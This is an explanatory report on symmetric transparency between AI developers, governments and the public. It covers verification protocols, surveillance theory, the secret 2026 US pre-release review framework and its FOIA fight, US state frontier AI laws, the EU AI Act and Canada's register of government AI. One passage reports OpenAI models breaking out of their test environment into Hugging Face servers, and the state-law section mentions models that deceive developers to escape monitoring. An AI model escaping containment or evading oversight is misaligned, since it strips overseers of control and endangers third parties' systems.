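# Symmetric transparency between AI developers, governments and the public

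## What symmetric transparency means and what is disputed about it

Symmetric transparency is an arrangement in which those who monitor others are also open to audit, though they need not disclose the same things. Governments increasingly want to look inside the companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time), but outsiders can see little of what governments do with that access or of the AI systems governments run. Proposals for symmetric transparency in AI governance respond to this imbalance. Writers on surveillance and privacy have argued about the idea since the 1990s, and their disagreement bears directly on how to design AI oversight.

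### The parties and what passes between them

Developers train the models and sell access to them, and regulators inspect them. States also build or buy AI for policing, welfare, migration control and national security, so the same government often both inspects AI and uses it. The public is affected by what both developers and governments do with AI.

Information moves most easily from developers to governments. The Next Web reported that by June 2026 five US laboratories had agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate their models before release, though the office in charge had no statutory authority and fewer than 200 staff. Governments share much less in return. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry could not find out which models the later review framework covered.

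Developers have been disclosing less to the public. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* follows six companies through an index of how much developers disclose. Among the six, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit under which companies publish some information and give more detail to "trusted actors", including their home governments.

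Governments disclose even less about their own systems. In the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), 58% of countries have some framework for AI transparency, while 18% require disclosure of the algorithmic systems that government itself uses. The first figure overstates transparency in practice, since in 60% of cases the index found no evidence of meaningful implementation. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), from OpenAI, itself a supplier, announces help for the bodies that oversee government use of AI in security work. Those bodies probably need the expertise, but it would come from a company with an interest in what they conclude.

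### Prover and Verifier

Rival states trust each other too little to rely on voluntary reports, and most technical thinking about how to check AI work starts from that problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow agreed rules. The party showing that it complies is the Prover, which may be a company or a government. The party checking is the Verifier, which may be a government body or a third party.

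The Prover first declares what it has done, such as which computing clusters it owns and which models it trained on them. The Verifier then checks that the declaration is accurate, that the declared activity follows the rules, and that no large activity has gone undeclared. Any enforcement comes afterwards. The rules, institutions and tools that make this process possible form a verification regime.

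Baker and colleagues develop the protocols but do not address which organisations should run them. They warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information and centralise power, and one of their guardrails requires several parties to approve any enforcement action. Symmetric transparency goes further by letting the roles swap, so that the laboratory is the Prover when the question is whether a model passed a safety test, and the regulator is the Prover when the question is whether it held two laboratories to the same standard.

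Proposals of this kind often include two cryptographic tools. The first, a cryptographic commitment, is a published code that fixes a hidden record, so nobody can later change the record unnoticed. Suppose a regulator chooses a pass mark before it sees any model. It joins the mark to a long random number, runs both through a hash function (a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters) and publishes the string. Outsiders cannot work out the mark from the string. When the regulator later reveals the mark and the random number, anyone can rerun the formula, and a changed mark would produce a different string. The commitment does not guarantee that the mark was sensible, or that a committed record was true when somebody wrote it.

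A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the usual classroom example, a colour-blind Verifier holds two balls that look identical to her, and a Prover claims that their colours differ. She hides the balls behind her back, either swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again and asks the Prover whether she swapped them. If the colours were the same, the Prover could only guess, and would get twenty rounds right about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers, she can be confident that the colours differ, but she still does not know which ball is which colour. In principle, a laboratory could similarly prove that a computation followed a rule without revealing the model.

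### Three meanings of symmetry

In *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, the accounting scholar David Heald (2022) classifies transparency by direction. Transparency is upwards when the governors can watch the governed, and downwards when the governed can watch their governors. It is inwards when outsiders can see into an organisation, and outwards when its members can see their surroundings. Heald calls the combination of all four "fully symmetric transparency". He does not recommend it in general, because whether it is better than some other combination depends partly on values and partly on evidence.

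The directions of transparency determine who can look at whom, but not what each side has to show, and "symmetric" can mean quite different things when applied to what they show. For example, a laboratory might have a new model, and a regulator might have a secret test of whether the model helps people make biological weapons.

Under identical disclosure, both sides give the same kinds of information to the same audience. If the laboratory has to publish test results, security incidents and internal safety memos for its models, the regulator publishes the same for whatever AI it runs. This rule is easy to state and fairly easy to check. It suits two states that both have laboratories, and the *AI 2040 transparency plan* comes close to it for a US-China agreement, with almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs made public immediately. It works less well between a regulator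 and a company, because the regulator may have no comparable model, and if it had to publish its tests whenever the laboratory did, the laboratory could train its next model on the regulator's questions.

Under reciprocal disclosure, the laboratory gives the regulator access to its model, and the regulator gives the laboratory the model's score, the reasoning behind it and a list of the officials who handled the files. Each can then detect the other's errors or deception, but the public cannot, and nothing in the arrangement prevents the two from making private agreements that suit them both. This is already a concern in the US. A source told Fortune that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed the US framework, and smaller laboratories fear rules that entrench the large ones.

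Compensating disclosure is based on the premise that a regulator should keep some secrets. The regulator withholds its test questions but publishes its decisions: which models it examined, how long it took, what it concluded and on what legal ground, and how often it allowed a release after a bad result. An independent auditor with clearance checks the published decisions against the closed files.

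An overseer that explains its procedures may become easier to evade. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) partly answers this concern with a mathematical model of an auditor who checks whether companies have removed people's data from trained models. Keeping the intensity of inspection secret gave the auditor an informational advantage, but announcing it beforehand made the regulation more cost-effective. The model covers only this one duty, and the result may not hold for weapons tests, where a single evasion could matter a great deal.

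### Watching back: Brin and Mann

The best-known case for reciprocity is *The Transparent Society*, a book from the late 1990s by the physicist and novelist David Brin. Its first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two future cities with cameras on every lamp post. In the first, the pictures go to police headquarters. In the second, any citizen can view any camera, including those in the police control room, and an officer arresting a shoplifter follows the rules carefully because strangers are watching. Homes in the second city stay private, and some indoor places ban the cameras.

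The argument behind the story has two parts. First, Brin predicts that surveillance tools will get smaller and cheaper whatever the law says, and that the rich and the police will have them in any case, so a ban would mostly keep them from everyone else. Second, Brin argues that criticism is the only remedy people have found for large mistakes, and that because leaders hate criticism, a society has to force accountability on them. Brin also observes that people want privacy for themselves and accountability for everyone else, a pattern familiar from disclosure disputes.

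Brin reports that crime in and near the camera zones of King's Lynn, an English town, fell to one seventieth of its former level. Those cameras sent their footage to the police, as in the first of Brin's two imagined cities. The drop in crime may help explain why cameras spread, but it doesn't show whether public access keeps the police honest.

Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto who has worn cameras and computers for decades, reached a similar position by experiment. *Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003) takes its title from the French for "to watch from below" and uses the word for the observation of authorities by the people under them. Its stated aim was greater equality between watcher and watched. In 2001, performers wearing cameras and screens went into the streets and shops of a Canadian city and recorded how people reacted. Passers-by often accepted being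 filmed. Surveillance staff generally did not, and they objected most in places that had the most cameras of their own, such as casinos and jewellery stores. They objected less when the wearer seemed unable to stop filming or seemed to be under orders to film. These were street performances rather than a controlled study, but the pattern suggests that officials tolerated observation when another authority appeared to have approved it.

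Mann (2004), in *Sousveillance*, used the word "equiveillance" for an equilibrium between watching from above and watching from below, and Mann (2009) compared it to the scales of justice. DATA-PSST's *In a Veillance Society, can we resist dataveillance of our selves?* (2014), summarising a later model by Mann and a co-author, lists the opposite condition, "McVeillance", in which an authority films people and forbids them to film back. A regulator that inspected AI laboratories while keeping its own methods classified would be in much the same position as that authority.

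Describing symmetric transparency as a balance leaves out what each side can do with what it sees. Mann and colleagues were uneasy about this from the start, conceding that universal watching in both directions might "only serve the ends of the existing dominant power structure".

### Schneier's objection and Brin's reply

In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008) argues that two parties can disclose the same thing and still widen the gap in power between them. A police officer who stops someone and learns their name can search databases, open a record or add the person to a watch list. The person can ask for the officer's name in return, but gains nothing comparable from it.

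Schneier suggests thinking of existing power as an exponent on the value of new information. As a hypothetical example, suppose the value of information is its quantity raised to the holder's power, and a citizen and an officer each go from two units to four. The citizen, with an exponent of 1, gains 2, while the officer, with an exponent of 3, gains 56 by going from 8 to 64.

Schneier concludes from this that forcing openness on government narrows the gap in power and is generally good, while forcing it on ordinary people widens the gap and is generally bad. The essay's main example is Erik Crespo, a seventeen-year-old who secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective denied under oath that the questioning had taken place. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced a perjury indictment.

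Brin replies, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, that the powerful gain most from secrets too, just as Schneier says they do from information. This is fair, but it only supports transparency for the powerful, which Schneier already accepts, and gives no reason to extend it to the weak.

Brin's second reply is that free societies have long dealt with unequal power by setting elites against one another, such as unions against management and regulators against magnates, and through campaign groups that pool their members' small individual power. Brin (2026) extends this to AI, hoping for systems varied enough to hold each other accountable. Brin concedes more here than he seems to notice. Unions can strike and regulators can fine, so accountability comes from their organised power, and visibility only helps them decide where to use it. Brin also claims, without citing a case, that judges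 throw out arrests of citizens who film the police "every time".

The third reply is the hardest to answer. If transparency should apply only to dangerous elites, someone has to decide who they are, and Brin expects elites to control that decision and exploit every exception.

Brin and Schneier both want cameras on the police, but they disagree about whether ordinary people must be visible too and who draws the line. For AI, Schneier's objection counts most heavily against identical disclosure, because the same document is more useful to a state that can block a product than to a company that cannot block a state. A frontier developer also fits neither half of the one-way rule, because it is powerful relative to the public and often weak relative to its own government. Scale at least partly answers Brin's question about the line. Baker and colleagues limit verification to projects that use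 thousands of high-end chips for months, which exempts hobbyists and small firms, but somebody still has to set the threshold and can do so in secret.

### Four tests for any regime

The first question about a proposed regime is who sees what. A requirement that a laboratory disclose its safety tests is incomplete until it specifies the audience, which might be the public, a regulator, a rival state or a few trusted companies. The same is true of any requirement to disclose information the regulator holds.

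Another question is how soon disclosure should happen. Heald separates transparency in retrospect, where an organisation works undisturbed and accounts for what it did at set times, from transparency in real time, where outsiders can observe it continuously. Real-time disclosure is more likely to disrupt the work and to encourage organisations to manage appearances. But delay also has a drawback in AI, because a public account of a release decision is of limited use once the model has been available for a year.

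A third test is who can check the disclosures. Heald calls transparency nominal when disclosures meet the rules but no audience can understand or use them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that this problem gets harder to fix as AI systems become more capable. For COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal sentencing, the obstacle is a trade secret, which forced disclosure could remove. As AI systems surpass the people overseeing them, disclosure stops being enough because those people can no longer evaluate what they receive. A published commitment has a similar weakness if nobody has the right to demand that the regulator open it.

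The last question is what follows from a breach. Crespo's recording mattered because perjury is a crime and a court was already in session. Often, one institution detects violations and another punishes them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, verifies nuclear commitments but refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. For a breach of an AI agreement, Baker and colleagues list options that include sanctions, export controls and matching the other side's non-compliance, and note that these have disadvantages for both sides.

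## The secret US framework for reviewing AI models before release

In the summer of 2026 the US government arranged to see the most capable American AI models before the public could use them, and it kept the rules secret. The episode is a good test case for symmetric transparency because most of its steps are dated and documented, and because some of the groups that objected to the secrecy wanted the government to test the models.

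### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and to design a "voluntary framework" with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered". Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners.

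The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The disclaimer limits only the powers that officials might claim under that section. Another clause preserves any powers agencies hold under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

The voluntary design was a compromise. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, secured the 30-day window and voluntary participation while others pushed for a mandatory scheme. Under a draft that Axios described in May, the window would have been at least 90 days.

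The order gave no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that had been testing models before release and publishing information about them. A source in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) said that CAISI had to take down an announcement of new testing agreements while the White House worked on the order. Gizmodo, relaying a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, reported that officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. If both accounts are right, the public lost one of its few sources of information about models while the government was arranging to get more information for itself.

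### Anthropic and OpenAI in June

On June 12 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive. The directive led to a worldwide suspension of access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the government had never before used this export-control power over access to an AI model. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, wrote the complaint to sue the agencies involved, so this is one party's version of events.

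Mythos 5 returned first to a limited set of trusted partners, and the government did not publish their names or its criteria for choosing them. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30, and the models were back on July 1. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the government had worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned.

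OpenAI's case involved no public order. On June 26, at the government's request, the company limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public on July 9, after more work with officials. Protect Democracy alleges that the two sides negotiated a private agreement, but pleads this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for a claim the plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

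By the time the voluntary framework was ready, every developer had seen the government take two leading models off the market in an afternoon. An unnamed source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". That is one person's description, but it fits the incentives, because a company can decline the review but can't know whether export controls will follow.

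### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official said the framework was complete by its deadline, around August 1. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The official implied that the document was unclassified, but said this was no reason to "broadcast" it to everyone.

Officials went through the framework with industry the next day. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. Three sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) said that only companies in the process would get the details. The secrecy may have hurt the programme. Semafor reported worries in the industry that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer because they did not know what they would be volunteering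 for.

The public knows about the framework's contents only through people briefed at those meetings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those that developers do not release for others to download) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the models are kept in high-security environments, only some employees can use them, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge.

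### The request and the reply

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the programme. It filed the requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that lets anyone ask for federal records. It also requested the same records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had announced in July without naming any participants.

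Protect Democracy also asked the agencies to hurry, arguing that developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the rules would shape several releases before an ordinary FOIA request produced anything. Congress also had to decide by September 30 whether to renew the liability protections on which GOLD EAGLE depends. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office and one of the four agencies, answered on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. None of the agencies had produced a record by September 1, when Protect Democracy sued.

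The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On October 30, ONCD replied for all four agencies and released nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal despite the September agreement. ONCD enclosed a Vaughn index with its letter, a list describing each withheld record and the legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) breaks the index down as follows.

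| Records withheld | Pages | Dates (2026) | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI laboratories identifying trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security information. Exemption 3 protects records that another statute keeps confidential, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and ONCD argues that the names of the partners come from customer lists that companies gave it in confidence. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation and legal advice. ONCD also wrote that it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release.

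The use of Exemption 1 for the framework is hard to reconcile with what the White House official implied in August, because the exemption applies only to information the government has properly classified. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed with the suit, argued that the June order classifies only the benchmarking. The finished document may contain classified passages, or somebody may have classified it later. A judge can make the agency explain, but Bot Mutiny's report of November 6 found no ruling on the exemptions in the case documents it reviewed.

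ONCD's answer on legal authority is odder, because the only record it cited is a draft order, which can't authorise anything. The draft was written nine days before the president signed the final version, and it includes discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. That discussion may well explain what the government thinks its authority is, but Exemption 5 is the exemption most likely to keep such advice private.

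The index still gave the public some new facts. Officials were clearing trusted partners by June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework that was supposed to govern the process. They were still clearing them on September 17, more than two weeks into the lawsuit. The index lists no record setting out the terms of GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for anything the government gave companies about it.

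### What the government learned and what the public learned

The four tests give very different results for the two directions. On who sees what, officials could examine unreleased models and had customer lists from the companies. Participating companies saw the framework, and three of them helped revise it. Everyone else had the text of the order, a press release about GOLD EAGLE, some leaks and the index.

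The government got its information before release, when it could still affect the outcome, while the public waited twelve weeks from the request to the index. Protect Democracy contrasts this with the industry's handling of an incident in July, when OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and two outside research groups had published their own analysis based on roughly 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents. The comparison is a little generous to the companies, since OpenAI invited the outside groups voluntarily, but it does show that detailed disclosure about a security matter can be quick.

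The ability to verify is also one-sided. The government can run its own tests instead of relying on developers' claims, but nobody outside can find out whether officials applied the same standard to two laboratories. The access logs would help trace a stolen model, but they would not show why one company waited thirty days and another waited ten. The reported terms do not include an outside auditor.

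The Commerce Department took ninety minutes to halt two products, while a member of the public who suspects the government of breaking its own rules can sue under FOIA and win, at most, documents. The June order also states that it creates no right enforceable against the United States, so a company that officials refuse as a trusted partner could not rely on the order in court.

### How much of the secrecy is justified

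There is a good case for keeping part of the framework secret. If the NSA published its benchmarks, developers could train their models to score well on them, and attackers would learn which hacking skills the agency can measure. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to identify companies that hold a powerful unreleased model. Companies might also share less with the government if they thought a FOIA request could expose their customers.

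The critics mostly accept this. Protect Democracy did not ask for the benchmarks or the thresholds. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, organised a letter to the president whose signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, on the free-market right, to the Center for American Progress, on the left. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) concedes that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but asks for the framework's standards, requirements and structure. The security argument looks weakest for these parts, because it's hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how a company applies for review or who decides an appeal. The government may have a better explanation for withholding all seven pages, but it has not given one in public.

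Many of these critics want the government to test models. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written on Protect Democracy's behalf, says that frontier models "should be rigorously tested for safety and security". Others think the government is doing too much. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that also signed the ARI letter, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime". Publishing the framework would help the first group judge whether the tests are any good and help the second find out whether they are optional.

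The complaint about legal authority is well supported. The government has named no statute for the framework or for GOLD EAGLE, and it has withheld the one record it cited about its authority. But Allen goes too far in writing that the government set up the process without "legal authority of any kind". A truly voluntary programme may not need a specific statute, and the June 12 directive invoked an existing export power, though that power may not cover AI models. The legal question depends on how voluntary the framework is in practice, which is hard to judge without reading it.

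Favouritism is so far only a fear, and no public evidence shows that any company won or lost trusted-partner status for a bad reason. Protect Democracy worries that influence or political loyalty could decide who gets early access, and ARI warns in its letter of regulatory capture, with the largest laboratories shaping rules that smaller ones cannot see. Both are possible, given that a few companies commented on the draft, officials choose partners by unknown criteria, and nobody has said whether any foreign government is among them. The fear also has some precedent in a separate dispute, in which a federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The 28 withheld emails and letters would probably not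 settle the matter, because they identify the partners that officials cleared. The criteria, if anyone has written them down, are more likely to be in the seven-page framework.

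## What developers and governments must disclose today

The federal review framework is unpublished, but public statutes set most of the other duties AI developers owe to governments. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that cover frontier models. Each law also specifies what the authority must publish in return, usually in far less text than the developer's duties take up. Separate and mostly weaker rules apply to the AI that governments use themselves.

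### What three states require of developers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois copied much of it. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits. SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027, though some of its duties start a year later.

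All three laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they put most of the duties on "large" developers, with revenues above $500 million a year. They cover catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

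A large developer must publish two kinds of document. The first is a safety framework, which explains, among other things, how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft and decides whether to release them. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The second is a transparency report for each new frontier model, due no later than the model's release. It summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

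New York and California impose very similar framework and report duties, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls identical. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires a description only of how it "approaches" each one. A vague framework that passes in California might not pass in New York.

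Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, a large developer sends a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. This may be the most valuable filing, because it concerns models that nobody outside the company can test. In California, the developer can choose a different reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the filings. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services has to agree to the change.

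Developers must also report critical safety incidents. SB 53 gives them 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

These deadlines apply only to a narrow set of incidents, which leaves out many events that a safety researcher would want to know about. If a thief copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the developer has to report it only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially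 greater catastrophic risk.

Developers can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The description is a little like a Vaughn index, which a federal agency prepares to justify withholding records under FOIA. A FOIA requester can challenge the agency's index in court, but only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties in these laws.

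### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, assesses internal controls, and discloses its own methods and conflicts of interest.

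The auditor gets access to whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. But the developer can forbid the auditor to copy files or take notes, and can require the auditor to read the files on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

If the Illinois Emergency Management Agency or the attorney general asks for the report, SB 315 also grants access "with redactions". A private auditor, chosen and paid by the developer, may therefore see more than the government does. The drafters apparently expected officials to receive some unredacted reports, because SB 315 exempts those from the state's freedom of information law. But SB 315 gives officials no clear right to demand one.

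The audit also doesn't cover incident reporting. It covers only the part of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, so an auditor could find a company fully compliant in a year when it failed to report an incident.

### What the states publish in return

All three states exempt the filings they receive from public-records law. In California, the exemption covers incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from employees under the law's whistleblower rules. The state constitution requires lawmakers to justify any limit on public access, and the Legislature's stated reason was that releasing these documents could endanger the public or hamper officials who are dealing with an incident.

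That is a good reason to withhold a new report about an unfixed weakness, but it is much weaker five years later, and the exemption has no end date. The exemption also covers whole documents regardless of their contents. When the White House cyber office withheld its records on the federal framework, it at least had to assert that it could not release any part of them. The text of SB 53 does not require California officials to consider whether they could release part of a document.

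The public is supposed to get a yearly summary instead of the filings. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. It must send the report to the Legislature and the governor, but SB 53 does not expressly require the office to publish it. The records exemption covers the filings but not the report, so a member of the public could presumably request a copy.

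New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Both can recommend changes to the law and include anything else officials consider relevant to the safety of frontier models. They too go to the governor and legislators. Both states must also publish a list of the large developers that have registered with them, so the public can at least see who is covered.

A developer with a reportable incident in Illinois in February 2027 has 72 hours to inform the state. The state's first account is due almost two years later and will not name the company. It may also contain little, because few companies are above the revenue threshold and few events meet the definition. The count for a year could easily be zero or one, and officials would find it hard to describe a single incident usefully without revealing which company was involved.

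The larger omission is that the reports cover what happened at the companies but not what officials did about it. None of the three laws requires the receiving office to publish how long it took to examine a report, what it concluded, or whether it treated two developers alike. These states have adopted only half of compensating disclosure, because they have closed the files to the public but mostly have not required anyone to publish the decisions.

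A developer that redacts a document must describe the redaction, but a state office that leaves information out of its yearly report, for instance to protect trade secrets or national security, does not have to disclose the omission. Officials must review incident reports from developers, but they only "may" review those from members of the public.

Two of the exemptions also cite the wrong section. The RAISE Act exempts internal-use reports made "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to make them is in section 1422. The Illinois exemption for employee reports refers to Section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably overlook both errors, though a determined requester could try to exploit them.

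New York could improve disclosure without new legislation. Its law lets the new office consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring information after a critical safety incident.

### What the state laws leave out

All three laws exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. The federal government is one of the most powerful users of AI, but if a federal agency lawfully used a frontier model in a way that endangered many people, the developer would not have to count that danger in its assessments. States may have had little choice about the exclusion, since they have limited power to regulate federal conduct.

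The frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois define a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation. Only a person can be a frontier developer, so a state agency that trained its own frontier model would have no obligations under either law. New York also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium for researchers, as well as universities doing academic research on AI.

Where California's SB 53 "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer, the contract prevails. In principle, a federal agency could write a confidentiality term that overrides the developer's duty to publish, and the public might never learn that the term existed. Whether such a term would prevail depends largely on how courts interpret "strictly".

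Federal rules could also replace the states' incident reporting. Each state's law lets officials designate an equivalent federal rule, and a developer that follows that rule then counts as complying with the state's. New York requires the developer to send the state a copy of whatever it reports to federal authorities. California and Illinois do not, so a switch to federal reporting could leave them with less information than they get now.

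### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers far more than frontier models. Its definitions of a provider, which develops AI, and a deployer, which uses it, both include public authorities (see the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A police force or benefits office that develops or uses AI is therefore subject to the Act unless an exclusion applies.

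Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act cover providers of general-purpose models. A provider has to keep technical documentation, give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, and publish a summary of the content used for training. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, the provider also has to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it does not clearly require disclosure about internal use, as the American state laws do.

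Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the confidentiality of what they learn, including trade secrets, source code, information whose release would undermine inspections or audits, and matters of public and national security. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. These rules give companies real protection against leaks, though a company would have trouble finding out whether an authority had deleted its files.

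The same article gives extra protection to police, border, immigration and asylum authorities that build high-risk systems themselves. Their technical documentation stays on their premises, where inspectors with the right security clearance can see it on request. A private company that builds a similar system must give its documentation to the regulator.

Under the widest exclusion, in Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" by any type of organisation, including private contractors. Because of the word "exclusively", if an intelligence service shares a system with the ordinary police, the police use should still fall under the Act. But the article sets out no procedure for checking a claim that a system has only security uses, and the claim is hard to question because the system appears in no register.

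The Act covers law enforcement's use of AI but keeps most information about it from the public. High-risk systems normally go into an EU database that anyone can search, and public authorities must register their use of them. Article 49(4) instead puts systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national supervisors can open. In the 2024 text, entries in that section also omit the description of the system's data and operating logic and the summary of how the system affects fundamental rights.

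The closed section holds less detail than the public one, even though only officials can read it. Publishing the logic of a border-screening tool could help smugglers avoid it, but that risk does not explain why a cleared supervisor should receive a less detailed entry. The supervisor can ask for documents separately, but must first know which system to ask about.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Osborne Clarke's marked-up version shows no change to the national-security exclusion. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main changes, including a larger enforcement role for the AI Office and a delay of many high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028. The delay affects transparency in both directions because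 the public database will probably contain little until those duties apply.

### Governments as users of AI

Canada has gone further than most countries in listing the AI its government uses. In November 2025 it published a register of 409 systems across the federal government. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined every entry. They tallied the structured fields, such as each system's developer, users and status, then coded the written descriptions for what they revealed about the algorithm, the surrounding bureaucracy and the people making decisions. The first author did the initial coding and the others refined it in discussion. They did not calculate how often coders agreed, so the counts are firmer evidence than the interpretations.

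Only 42 organisations appear in the register, out of more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Some of the others may not use AI, but it would be surprising if none did. About 86% of the systems are for government employees rather than the public. About 21% use personal information, and 24% of entries do not specify their data practices. Outside vendors developed 38% of the systems, including 46 systems from Microsoft.

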